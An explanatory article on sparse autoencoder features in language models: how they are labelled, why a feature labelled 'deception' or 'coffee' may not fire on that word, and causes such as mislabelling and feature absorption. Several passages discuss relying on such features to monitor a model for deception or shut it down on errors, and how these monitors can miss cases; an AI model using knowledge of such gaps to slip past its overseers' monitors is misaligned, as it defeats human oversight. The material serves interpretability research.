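# Is a sparse autoencoder feature a concept feature if it does not fire on the concept's name?

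## How a feature is found, labelled and said to stand for a concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites that activity as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero at any one moment. Each position in the list is a *feature*. The number in that position is the feature's *activation*, and the feature *fires* when its activation is above zero. Features have no names after training, so a person or a second language model gives each one a *label*, usually by reading the passages on which its activation is highest (its *top examples*) and describing what they have in common.

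A feature may not behave as its label suggests. Suppose that a feature's top twenty examples all show one person deceiving another, such as a husband hiding a debt or a car dealer winding back an odometer. The label "deception" seems clearly correct. The feature could still stay at zero on every token of the sentence "The seminar was about deception", including "deception".

That case is invented, but similar real ones exist. *SAEExplainer* (2026), a paper on training a language model to write better labels, describes a feature labelled broadly as web development instructions on Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which responded to something much narrower, code in the Dart programming language. Another feature had a label about third-person singular verbs, but texts written to fit that label did not activate it either.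 It responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both examples showcase a new method, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

Labels matter because few people have time to examine the features they describe. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) calls labels the primary interface to features and imagines a researcher who reads the label "deception" and relies on that feature to monitor a model. The researcher needs an activation of zero to mean that no deception is present.

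### Tokens, activations and the autoencoder

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an *activation vector*, from that token and the ones before it. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because most single neurons respond in largely unrelated contexts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, and that a model can hold more concepts than the space has dimensions if the directions are only almost perpendicular. An SAE is meant to recover those directions.

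The first half of the network, the encoder, computes the features. For the activation vector $x$ of one token, the activation of feature $i$ is

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a list of weights and $b_i$ is a single number, both learned in training, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. If $b_i$ is −2 and the product $w_i \cdot x$ is 1.7 on the word "deception", the sum is −0.3 and the activation is zero. The activation would also be zero on a word unrelated to deceit, so it doesn't show how close the feature came to firing.

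The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector. It has one fixed direction $d_i$ for each feature and adds these up in proportion to the activations:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training then adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which penalizes every active feature, with $\lambda$ setting how strongly. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise shrink it, without changing the reconstruction, by making activations tiny and directions very long. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three SAEs this way on the company's Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than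 300 of these fired on any given token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

There is another way to force sparsity. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and used a rule they call TopK:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}))$$

The TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the loss consists only of the reconstruction error. A feature can have a sizeable positive value on the word "deception" and still be set to zero because $k$ other features had larger values. A third design, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own threshold and sets the feature to zero unless its value exceeds that threshold.

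Neither loss contains a term for concepts. Training rewards an SAE for rebuilding vectors with few active features. If the SAE can rebuild the vectors of some deceptive texts without the general deception feature, training does not push that feature to fire on those texts. This can happen when a more specific feature supplies the general feature's part of the reconstruction, which researchers call *absorption*.

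### From activations to a label

*A Weight-Based OOC Explanation of SAE Features* (2026) points out that features emerge from training unlabelled, so people have to infer their meaning afterwards. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open pipeline that does this in bulk for about $200 per million features.

To label features, researchers first run a corpus through the model and record where each feature fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of text, in stretches of 256 tokens. The choice of corpus affects which features can be labelled. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features in an average layer never fired on this text, so there was nothing to label them from. On a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, the share fell to 1%.

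Next, software ranks the passages by activation and cuts a short window out of each, commonly around the token where the activation peaks. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses windows of 32 tokens centred on the peak and rescales the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined the examples that Neuronpedia keeps with its label-scoring runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. These windows were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of those where the feature fired, the activation peaked at the middle token.

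Cutting an example down to the text around the firing token loses information. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, kept ten tokens on either side of the firing token and ran the shortened texts back through Gemma 2 2B. In SAEs with about 65,000 features, 51% of the features they evaluated fired on fewer than 90% of their own shortened examples. In SAEs with a million features, 79% did. Part of what made those features fire was presumably outside the window, so anyone who writes a label from the window alone will miss it.

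The windows then go to a person or to an *explainer*, a language model instructed to describe what they share. The prompt marks the tokens on which the feature fired. In a 2024 post, EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, gave the example of three passages with the marked phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", which are easy to label as idioms. Real cases are often less clear. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 windows per feature. One feature fired on text about people who "circle back", on text about people forced to retreat, and on the term "regression". The explainer labelled it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or a reversal.

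In its labelling prompt, *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) gives the explainer a random sample of activations as well as the strongest ones. It also asks the explainer to consider which tokens the feature makes the model more likely to output, because *output features* are easier to describe by those tokens than by the text they fire on. Finally, it tells the explainer that abstaining is better than forcing a label.

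Finally, the label goes into a database. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the typical label length as 10 to 20 tokens. Feature 794 in one of the GPT-2 small SAEs on Neuronpedia has two labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "words related to dishonesty and deceit", and GPT-4o mini wrote "terms related to deceit and deception". Both describe vocabulary, meaning *mentions* of deceit. A reader who shortens either label to "deception" loses the difference between a mention and an *instance*, which is a text in which somebody deceives somebody, whether or not the word appears. The modest approach of *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) has some merit. It uses such labels only as "brief interpretability anchors" and treats Neuronpedia's descriptions as a cross-check.

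The methods above start from a feature, look at the text it fires on, and then describe it in words. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) distinguishes this bottom-up approach from a top-down one, which starts from a concept and looks for features associated with it. Templeton and colleagues used the top-down approach when they gave Claude 3 Sonnet phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and selected the five features that activated most strongly on the last token. A feature found this way fires on the name by construction. A bottom-up label doesn't guarantee this, because the procedure doesn't require anyone to test the feature on the name.

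### What the examples leave out

If the explainer receives only the top examples, it has no information about weaker activations. Templeton and colleagues describe a Golden Gate Bridge feature whose strongest activations are essentially all references to the bridge, while the weaker ones include other tourist attractions, similar bridges and assorted monuments. A label based only on the strongest activations would fit those but could miss the rest. EleutherAI found that such labels are narrow, and that for GPT-2 features they scored worse than labels written from examples across the whole range. Wider sampling can cause the opposite error. When Paulo and colleagues drew examples from each tenth of the activation range, some labels became too broad to capture anything meaningful.

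For the question here, the more serious gap is text that is about the concept but does not make the feature fire. Better sampling of activations can't fill this gap, because strong, middling and weak examples all come from text where the feature fired. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests. Reading its activating examples can't show whether it fires on all harmful requests.

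### Precision and sensitivity

A feature's *precision* is the fraction of the texts it fires on that contain the concept. Its *sensitivity*, also called recall, is the fraction of the texts containing the concept that it fires on. The invented numbers below describe a feature labelled "deception" on a corpus of 1,000,000 text windows, of which 1,000 contain deception.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
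|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Feature does not fire | 810 | 998,990 | 999,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 190/200, or 0.95, and sensitivity is 190/1,000, or 0.19. The feature misses about four deceptions out of five, but its top 20 examples can still all fit the label. Twenty windows drawn at random from the 200 would all contain deception about one time in three. The top-ranked windows usually fit the label more often than a random draw, since Templeton and colleagues found that features become less specific as activation weakens.

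Adding a few random windows on which the feature does not fire would hardly help the explainer. Only 810 of those 999,800 windows contain deception, so a sample of 20 has about a 1.6% chance of including even one. The table is also consistent with every window that contains the word "deception" being among the 810.

Precision is much easier to measure than sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues, who call precision specificity, had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features against a rubric, and it rated all the strong activations as highly consistent with the proposed interpretation. They had more difficulty with sensitivity, because measuring it requires an unbiased supply of texts about the concept and because a feature may represent something more specific than its label suggests. As a basic check, they tested the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden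 Gate Bridge in several languages, with any English in parentheses removed. In each language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one feature, whose subject is unusually well defined.

Tian and colleagues tested features without using their labels. They gave a language model 15 activating examples of a feature, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many made the feature fire. In an SAE with a million features, most did well. But among 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test, 82 (6%) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 (under 2%) on a fifth or fewer. Eight never fired, three of them possibly because the generated passages opened directly with the text meant to activate the feature. These shares are small, but the researchers had already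 removed rare features and features that needed a longer context. The test is also lenient for the question here, because the new texts are modelled on the feature's own examples, and a label can easily cover much more than those.

How much low sensitivity should count against a feature depends on what "standing for a concept" requires. Templeton and colleagues set out to establish two claims about each feature they interpreted: that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that changing the activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The feature in the table easily meets the first requirement, and its 810 misses are irrelevant to the second. *Position* (2025), which supports using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, gives a stricter definition of an interpretable feature, as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. By that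 definition the feature in the table is not a deception feature, because its value can be zero whether or not deception is present.

### A swap in the vocabulary

Many papers use "precision" and "recall" to describe the label instead of the feature, which swaps the two quantities. EleutherAI treats a label as a classifier that predicts whether the feature will fire. Its example, from Gao and colleagues, is a feature that fires on "stop" only after words like "don't". The label "the word stop" covers nearly all the text on which the feature fires, so the label has high recall, but it also predicts firing in many places where the feature doesn't fire, so the label has low precision. The feature itself has low sensitivity, because it fires on only a few of the texts that fit its label.

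| In the invented case | As a measure of the feature | As a measure of the label |
|---|---|---|
| 190 of the 200 windows where the feature fires | precision 0.95 | recall 0.95 |
| 190 of the 1,000 windows with the concept | sensitivity 0.19 | precision 0.19 |

Gao and colleagues warn of explanations with "good recall but poor precision", where the feature looks good from its top examples but fails to fire on much of what the label covers. From here on, precision and sensitivity refer to the feature, not the explanation.

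### Three readings of a zero

The fractions don't explain why a feature stays at zero on the name in its label. There are three readings:

- The label is wrong, and the feature responds to something else that its top examples happened to share, as with "Hates" in film titles.
- The feature does track the concept but misses some cases, and texts containing the name are among the cases it misses.
- The name is a poor test of the concept, because a feature that responds to people deceiving each other need not respond to a sentence that only uses the word.

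## The first view: the label is wrong

On this view, the feature behaves consistently but its label is wrong. A label is a guess based on a few passages, which usually have more than one thing in common. In the invented deception case, the husband hiding a debt and the dealer winding back an odometer are both deceiving somebody, but both passages are also about money, so we can't tell from these top examples which of the two the feature responds to. A sentence such as "The seminar was about deception" separates them because it names deception but doesn't mention money. If the feature doesn't fire on that sentence, that is evidence against the label, provided that the name is a fair test.

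### Patterns that changed with the corpus

This worry is older than SAEs for language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined single neurons in BERT, Google's 2018 language model. They gave it 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron, they read the sentences that activated it most.

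The top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer followed a different pattern in each collection of text. In the Quora questions, they were questions about what a song meant, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described people taking objects out of bags and pockets. Anyone who had used only one collection would have labeled the neuron confidently, and the other two would have contradicted that label.

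To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying whether they were a neuron's top examples or a random draw. Both annotators assigned to a set found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets, so the patterns in the top examples were mostly real. But a neuron's pattern often changed from one collection to another, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

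The annotators also judged sets of top examples for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of a layer's neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of these sets, although nobody would expect such combinations to stand for concepts. A pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the thing being labelled has a single meaning.

Bolukbasi and colleagues checked this without relying on annotators. They sorted the sentences in each collection into five groups by activation and looked for words whose frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In any one collection, 23% to 30% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed one in all four. If the trends in the four collections were unrelated, that figure would be about 0.5%, so a few directions probably do have a meaning that holds across collections, as the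 researchers also concluded.

They name three causes of the illusion:

- Each collection covers its own narrow slice of English. A simple linear classifier could tell from BERT's activations which collection most sentences came from.
- BERT places sentences with similar content near each other. The sentences at the far end of any direction are often neighbours, so they share a topic even if the direction has no meaning of its own.
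- People differ in how readily they see patterns. One of the six annotators found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

Unusual sentences made the illusion stronger. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top activations, so annotators saw some of the same sentences for several neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed those outliers.

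This may apply less to SAE features than to neurons, since Templeton and colleagues found that labels predicted the activations of 100 random features significantly better than those of 100 random neurons. A varied corpus may also help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) examined neurons that promote one particular next token, using a corpus built from many smaller datasets. Each neuron's top examples came from at least two of those datasets, which makes a shared pattern more convincing. According to the paper, the illusion could still return if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. SAE features could have the same problem.

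### The Golden Gate Bridge dispute

The best-known SAE feature, Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature, drew a related objection. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post written soon after their paper appeared, compares naming the feature after the bridge to naming water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate the feature's activations from 0, for text to which the feature was completely irrelevant, to 3, for text that it cleanly identified. Most of the activations are weak, and the post points out that the median text on which the feature fires is "irrelevant" to the bridge by the paper's own ratings. The post estimates by eye from the published graph that the label fits less than 10% of the activations.

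Templeton and colleagues had already given part of an answer in their paper, where they argue that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. They didn't expect very weak activations to mean much, and had seen that setting them to zero could make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. In a reply to the post, a former co-author of the critic agreed that nobody should interpret a feature by its maximum activation, but proposed weighting each activation by its size.

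The weighting can change the result a great deal. Suppose that a feature fires 100 times: 90 times on irrelevant text with an activation of 1, and 10 times on the bridge with an activation of 30. The label fits 10% of the firings, but it accounts for 300 of the 390 units of total activation, or 77%. (These numbers are invented.)

Weighting makes sense for finding out what the feature mostly contributes to the model, but it is less useful for an alarm. The post gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that is shut down when a "code error" feature fires. A low threshold would cause too many false alarms, and a high one would miss some real errors.

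Neither way of counting can detect a feature that does not fire on its name, because a text with zero activation adds nothing to either total. Rounding weak activations down to zero would even add cases where the feature does not fire. The post proposes a more direct test: searching a corpus for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activation on each occurrence. The bridge feature would probably do well, since its strongest examples contain that phrase. The objection to its label is that the feature also fires on too many other things.

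### Why labels come out too broad

A feature is more likely not to fire on the concept's name when its label is broader than the feature, as with the label "the word stop". *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* explains why such a label can go unnoticed. Suppose a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and every "Tom" in the corpus follows "Hello". The explainer will probably leave this condition out of the label. No passage in the corpus contradicts the label, so it gets a perfect score when software checks it against more text from the same corpus. But the feature would not fire if someone typed "Tom" on its own.

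The paper lists this bias among its limitations, although its explainer received passages from across the activation range and some on which the feature didn't fire. To estimate roughly how large the problem is, the researchers asked language models to turn some of the labels into regular expressions (search patterns for exact strings of characters), then compared the matches with the places where the feature fired. About half of these labels were essentially perfect, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of at least 99.5 out of 100. The others were too broad to varying degrees.

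The researchers describe this check as informal, and it works only for labels about particular words or characters, such as the word "potential". Many of the most predictive features in their detectors have labels of this kind. No regular expression can identify deception, so the result doesn't give an error rate for abstract labels like "deception". But there is little reason to expect those labels to be more accurate, because they leave more room for unstated conditions.

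Gao and colleagues had tried to measure the same bias earlier. Checking English labels with GPT-4 was too expensive, so they used an improved version of a method called Neuron to Graph, which writes labels mechanically:

1. It takes a passage that makes the feature fire and finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the original activation.
2. It replaces each remaining token with a blank. If the feature still fires, that position becomes a wildcard.
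3. It collects the resulting patterns from up to 16 firings and tests them on 16 others.

Their two worked examples gave very different results. One feature fired at 97% of the places that matched its patterns, and the patterns found 56% of its firings. For the other, the figures were 6% and 5%. A bad result may only mean that the feature responds to something more complicated than the short word sequences this method can express. A trend that Gao and colleagues describe matters more for written labels. As SAEs grow, their features become sparser and more specific, so a broad label becomes a worse description.

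### What happens when the label changes

The strongest evidence for this view comes from changing a feature's label without changing the feature. *SAEExplainer* rewards its labelling model according to how strongly the feature fires on texts that a second model writes from each label. The table gives the results for the Dart and "Hates" features, whose broad labels came from Neuronpedia, and for two cases whose broad labels came from an early stage of the paper's own model.

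| Broad label | Narrower label | Texts written from the broad label | Texts written from the narrower label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web development or programming instructions | The Dart programming language and its core library | activation 0 | activation 135.5 |
| Third-person singular verbs ending in "-s" | Film titles with the word "Hates" | activation 0 | activation 12.4 |
| Naval ships and their specifications | Shipbuilding and commissioning, especially for the Royal Navy | success rate 0 | success rate 1.0 |
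| HTML tags and their attributes | HTML tags for superscript | success rate 0 | success rate 1.0 |

Each broad label is true of the texts that make its feature fire. Dart is a programming language, "hates" is a third-person singular verb, and a superscript tag is an HTML tag. But each label also covers a great deal of other text. For the Dart and "Hates" features, the narrower label also led to a text with a higher activation than the maximum recorded on Neuronpedia (80.6 and 3.0, respectively).

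These zeros are also harder to explain away than a zero on a name. The text for the verb label, about an analyst who "checks the figures twice before she signs the report", contains several verbs but doesn't mention verbs as a topic. The text for the web development label gives instructions for an HTML template. Someone who thinks names are poor tests has no objection to either text, because both are instances of the labelled concepts.

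The four chosen cases could be unusual, but the paper also reports averages for features its model hadn't seen in training. It compared labels in six SAEs, two for each of three language models, by how often texts written from a label activated the feature. Neuronpedia's default labels scored between 16% and 38%, and labels by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 19% and 56%. *SAEExplainer*'s labels scored between 27% and 58% and were the highest in all six comparisons. Rewriting a label doesn't change the feature, so the default labels themselves must have caused a sizeable share of their failures.

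The label "Film titles with the word 'Hates'" may itself be too narrow. The reward in training depended on the single highest activation among the texts for a label, which favored labels that name one very effective trigger and ignore the others. Even the best labels also failed on more than 40% of the texts. These failures could be due to labels that are still wrong or to features that miss cases, and the averages don't separate the two.

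### Silent on "coffee"

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, report a case that matches the original puzzle almost exactly. They tested a public set of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. One feature in layer 18 is labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It does not fire on the word "coffee" by itself, but it fires on words that follow "cup of" or "drank", including "poison" in "cup of poison".

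One correction to the label would explain both results. If the feature responds to whatever somebody is drinking, it should not fire on "coffee" alone but should fire on a cup of poison. Its top examples would still mostly be about wine and coffee, because people write about drinking those much more often than about drinking poison. The rival explanation, that this is a feature for drinks that happens to miss "coffee", does not explain why it fires on poison. Ronge and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that the feature is too dependent on context to be interpretable, at least under its current description.

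In a second case that comes close, a feature in layer 27 with the label "words related to coffee" fired only on "frappuccino" and "arabica" among the coffee terms that the researchers tried. Other clear published examples of a feature that does not fire on the word in its label seem to be scarce. Few people may look for such features, but they may also be rare. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features with "coffee" in the label across the model's layers, and every coffee feature they checked fired on at least one token in their list of coffee terms.

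The list also showed that a tester who checks only a word's last token can easily miss a feature's response to the word. Llama 3.1 splits "cappuccino" into several tokens, and the coffee features that respond to the word fire only on "app".

Other features in the study have labels that are wrong in a way that a test on the name would not reveal:

- A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" fires on the letters "coff", so it responds to "coffin" as well.
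- A feature labelled for the word "Morocco" and related concepts also fires on "morsel" and "morals".
- A feature for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" fires on "exposure" in a passage about camera settings.
- A feature labelled as references to climate change fires on more than 96% of all tokens.

The first three fire on the main word in their labels, and the fourth almost certainly does too. For the "coff" feature, more evidence comes from *steering*, which means changing a feature's activation while the model writes. The researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but when they strongly suppressed the feature, it used other words, such as "casket". This effect matches the letters "coff" and not the drink, so the label is clearly wrong.

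Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between similar features. Layer 18 has five features for coffee and related subjects, and the researchers chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for the feature about cafés and coffee culture. Only two of the five lists activated their own feature more strongly than the other four. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the feature for wine and coffee, which needs a phrase like "cup of" before it fires, but a reader who has only the labels doesn't know that.

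These examples were all hand-picked from one model, and Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They also found features whose labels fit well. One in the same layer, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", fires on coffee in English, German and Japanese, whatever the surrounding words.

### A wrong label or a faulty feature

A wrong label or a faulty feature can explain why a feature doesn't fire on the concept's name. Ronge and colleagues raise this problem with the "exposure" feature. They ask whether it combines several human concepts, whether its label is inaccurate, or whether the steering failed, and they don't claim to know. Anyone who blames the label has to explain why the feature isn't at fault.

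Finding a new label that fits isn't enough. Suppose a feature fires on nearly every kind of deception but never on insurance fraud. Someone could relabel it "deception other than insurance fraud", and not firing on insurance fraud would no longer count as an error. The same can be done for any feature by adding the missed cases to its label as exceptions. If this were always allowed, no feature could be faulty.

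A new label should at least predict results that were not used to write it. Templeton and colleagues tested a feature this way after it fired on a misspelled variable name in Python code. It did not fire on the same misspelling in a set of walking directions, which ruled out typing errors in general. It did fire on a division by zero, which ruled out a feature limited to typing errors in code. They labelled it as a feature for errors in code, and further examples from the corpus, such as writing to a null pointer, fit that label. The fact that the feature did not fire on ordinary prose was not a defect, because it helped show what the feature represents.

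Accurate prediction doesn't always show that a label is right, however. "Deception other than insurance fraud" might perfectly predict when the feature fires on new text. It would still be odd to say that the feature represents a concept with that exception built in, when the exception may only reflect how the SAE split deception among its features. If another feature fires on insurance fraud instead, "deception" may have been a reasonable label for the first feature, even though it misses those texts.

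## The second view: the feature tracks the concept but misses cases

The label may also be right and the feature incomplete. If the deception feature misses insurance fraud because another feature fires on it instead, that would be a case of absorption, the best understood cause of gaps in a feature. Absorption follows from the training loss, so there is no reason to expect longer training on the same loss to remove it.

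### Why training leaves gaps

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the phenomenon and explained it with the word "short", which starts with S. Suppose the model has one direction for "starts with S", written $s$, and another for the word "short", written $t$. The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and both are present at strength 1 when the model reads "short". Ignoring everything else, the activation vector on "short" is $s + t$. On another word that starts with S, such as "sand", only $s$ is present.

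An SAE with a separate feature for each direction rebuilds $s + t$ by activating both at 1, which costs 2 in the sparsity penalty (leaving out the factor $\lambda$). It could instead use one feature that points along the sum:

$$s + t = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{s + t}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The fraction has length 1, so it can serve as a decoder direction. An activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, then reconstructs the vector exactly. The reconstruction error is zero either way, but the sparsity penalty is smaller with one feature, so the loss is lower.

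This only works if the general feature does not fire on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would contain $s$ twice. Encoder weights of $s - t$ prevent it from firing there, since their dot product with $s + t$ is 1 − 1 = 0. Their dot product with $s$ is 1, so the feature still fires on "sand".

| | Separate features | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" feature on "sand" | 1 | 1 |
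| "Starts with S" feature on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" feature on "short" | 1 | 1.41 |
| Total penalty on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

The figure of 1.41 applies when every decoder direction has length 1. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of SAE quality, describes this as the standard design. The penalty that Templeton and colleagues used also gives 1.41, because it multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction. Chanin and colleagues let the length grow without penalizing it, so in their proof the penalty falls from 2 to 1.

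Their proof also covers partial absorption. If the "short" feature has taken over a share $\delta$ of $s$, the penalty on "short" is $2 - \delta$. If the length of the direction counts, the penalty is $(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which also falls steadily, from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Training makes small adjustments that lower the loss, and here every small step towards absorption lowers it.

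The proof only compares solutions of this one form, so it doesn't show that training a real SAE will produce one. To see what training does, Chanin and colleagues built artificial activation vectors from four perpendicular directions and trained an SAE with four features on them. When the directions appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one direction appear only when another, more common one was also present. The feature for the common direction now fired only when the rarer direction was absent, and the feature for the rarer direction reconstructed both directions. The other two features were unaffected.

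Less tidy conditions weakened the effect without removing it. When the strength of the common direction varied, its feature still fired alongside the rarer direction, but at 0.22 instead of 1.00, and it dropped to zero once the common direction's strength fell to 0.75. In another run, the rarer direction appeared on its own 5% of the time, and the common direction's feature fell only to 0.67 when both were present. Whether such a feature "misses" a case depends on the threshold, since an activation of 0.22 counts as firing if the threshold is zero but not if an alarm requires 0.5.

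Absorption also appeared in a variant of the TopK design, which has no sparsity penalty. If one feature can represent what would otherwise take two, this frees one of the $k$ places for another feature, and the reconstruction improves.

### The first-letter task

To look for absorption in a real language model, Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word as their concept because the right answer is never in dispute. They gave Gemma 2 2B lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give, and recorded the activation vector on that word's token.

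The spelling of a word shows whether it starts with S, but the researchers also needed to know whether the model's activations contain that information. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts the first letter from the activation vector. If the probe gets a word right and the SAE feature doesn't fire, the information was there and the feature missed it.

They then took public SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features and, for each letter, picked the feature whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe's. None of the SAEs matched the probe. The letter features tended to have high precision and low sensitivity in SAEs with few active features per token, and the other way round in SAEs with many.

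Feature 6510 in a layer 3 SAE looks like a feature for words that start with S (F1 score of 0.81). In a sample prompt with several such words, it fired on all of them except "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fired on that word instead.

So far this might just mean that one feature failed and an unrelated one happened to fire. The researchers used three further results to argue that feature 1085 had taken over the missing information:

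- Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction. That is only about a fifth of the figure for feature 6510, but feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on its own words. It therefore adds a similar amount of "starts with S".
- Setting a feature to zero and measuring what changes is called ablation. The researchers compared the model's output score for the right letter with its average score for the wrong ones. Ablating feature 1085 shrank that lead by more than 6. No other feature came close to 0.5.
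- When they removed the part of feature 1085 that lay along the probe's direction and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. The model had been using the "starts with S" component and not some other part of the feature.

This is strong evidence for one word. Steering the model with the letter feature will also fail on the words the feature misses. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the model name a different first letter by setting the correct letter's feature to zero and activating another letter's feature. The edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others.

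Feature splitting is milder but can look the same. In one SAE, two features match the probe for L. Feature 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and feature 7657 fires on those that start with a capital. Feature 7112 stays at zero on "LIFT", which would look like a missed case if someone had labelled the feature "starts with L", but adding "lowercase" would fix the label. The gap in feature 6510 has no such natural description. "Starts with S, except for 'short' and some other words" is accurate, but it is a list of exceptions rather than a concept anyone would have proposed.

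### How often absorption happens

Chanin and colleagues measured how often cases like "short" occur. To exclude ordinary splitting, they allowed several features per letter, adding one whenever it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. They counted a word as a case of absorption if the probe classified it correctly, none of the letter's features fired, and one other feature aligned at least slightly with the probe's direction and had an ablation effect at least 1.0 larger than any other feature's. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

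They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features per token. Their count is deliberately conservative. It excludes words for which the letter's feature fires weakly or two other features together represent the letter. They also stopped at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by the next layer the model has already copied the first letter to the position where it will write its answer, so ablating anything on the original word has little effect.

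Karvonen and colleagues changed the measure for their benchmark so that it covers all three situations. Instead of ablating a feature, their version compares how much it contributes along the probe's direction with how much of that direction the activation vector contains. If $p$ is the probe's direction, the share for feature $j$ is

$$\frac{f_j(x)\,(d_j \cdot p)}{x \cdot p}$$

This works at any layer and doesn't need the model to perform a task. However, a large share shows that the feature carries the information, but not that the model uses it, which ablation had established for "short".

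Karvonen and colleagues measured absorption this way in more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Wider SAEs had more absorption in every design, though the increase was slight in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality at once. SAEs with more active features per token had less absorption.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful source for actual rates. They ran 36 SAEs from the same collection, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, on 168,964 tokens from the model's vocabulary. They used the benchmark's thresholds, including a minimum share of 40%, but counted only words on which the letter's own features had zero activation.

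| SAEs | Absorption rate, averaged over the letters |
|---|---|
| TopK, 65,000 features, 20 to 40 active per token | 22% to 32% |
| TopK, any width, 160 or more active per token | at most 2.4% |
| ReLU, any width or sparsity | at most 7.8% |

The low figure for ReLU SAEs is surprising, because Karvonen and colleagues found that design to be the worst of the seven for absorption. The different counting rules may explain it. Zhang and colleagues also point out that their sparsest ReLU SAEs had no proper feature for many letters, so other features had little to absorb. An SAE can therefore have a low absorption rate and still miss many words.

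In the widest TopK SAEs that Zhang and colleagues studied, raising the number of active features per token to 640 largely closed the gaps, but the feature for a letter was no longer specific to it. When a more specific feature fired, the letter's feature fired along with it 41% of the time with 40 active features, 91% with 160, and 99% with 640. But with 640, the feature chosen for one letter fired on at least half the words for each of about nine of the 26 letters, on average.

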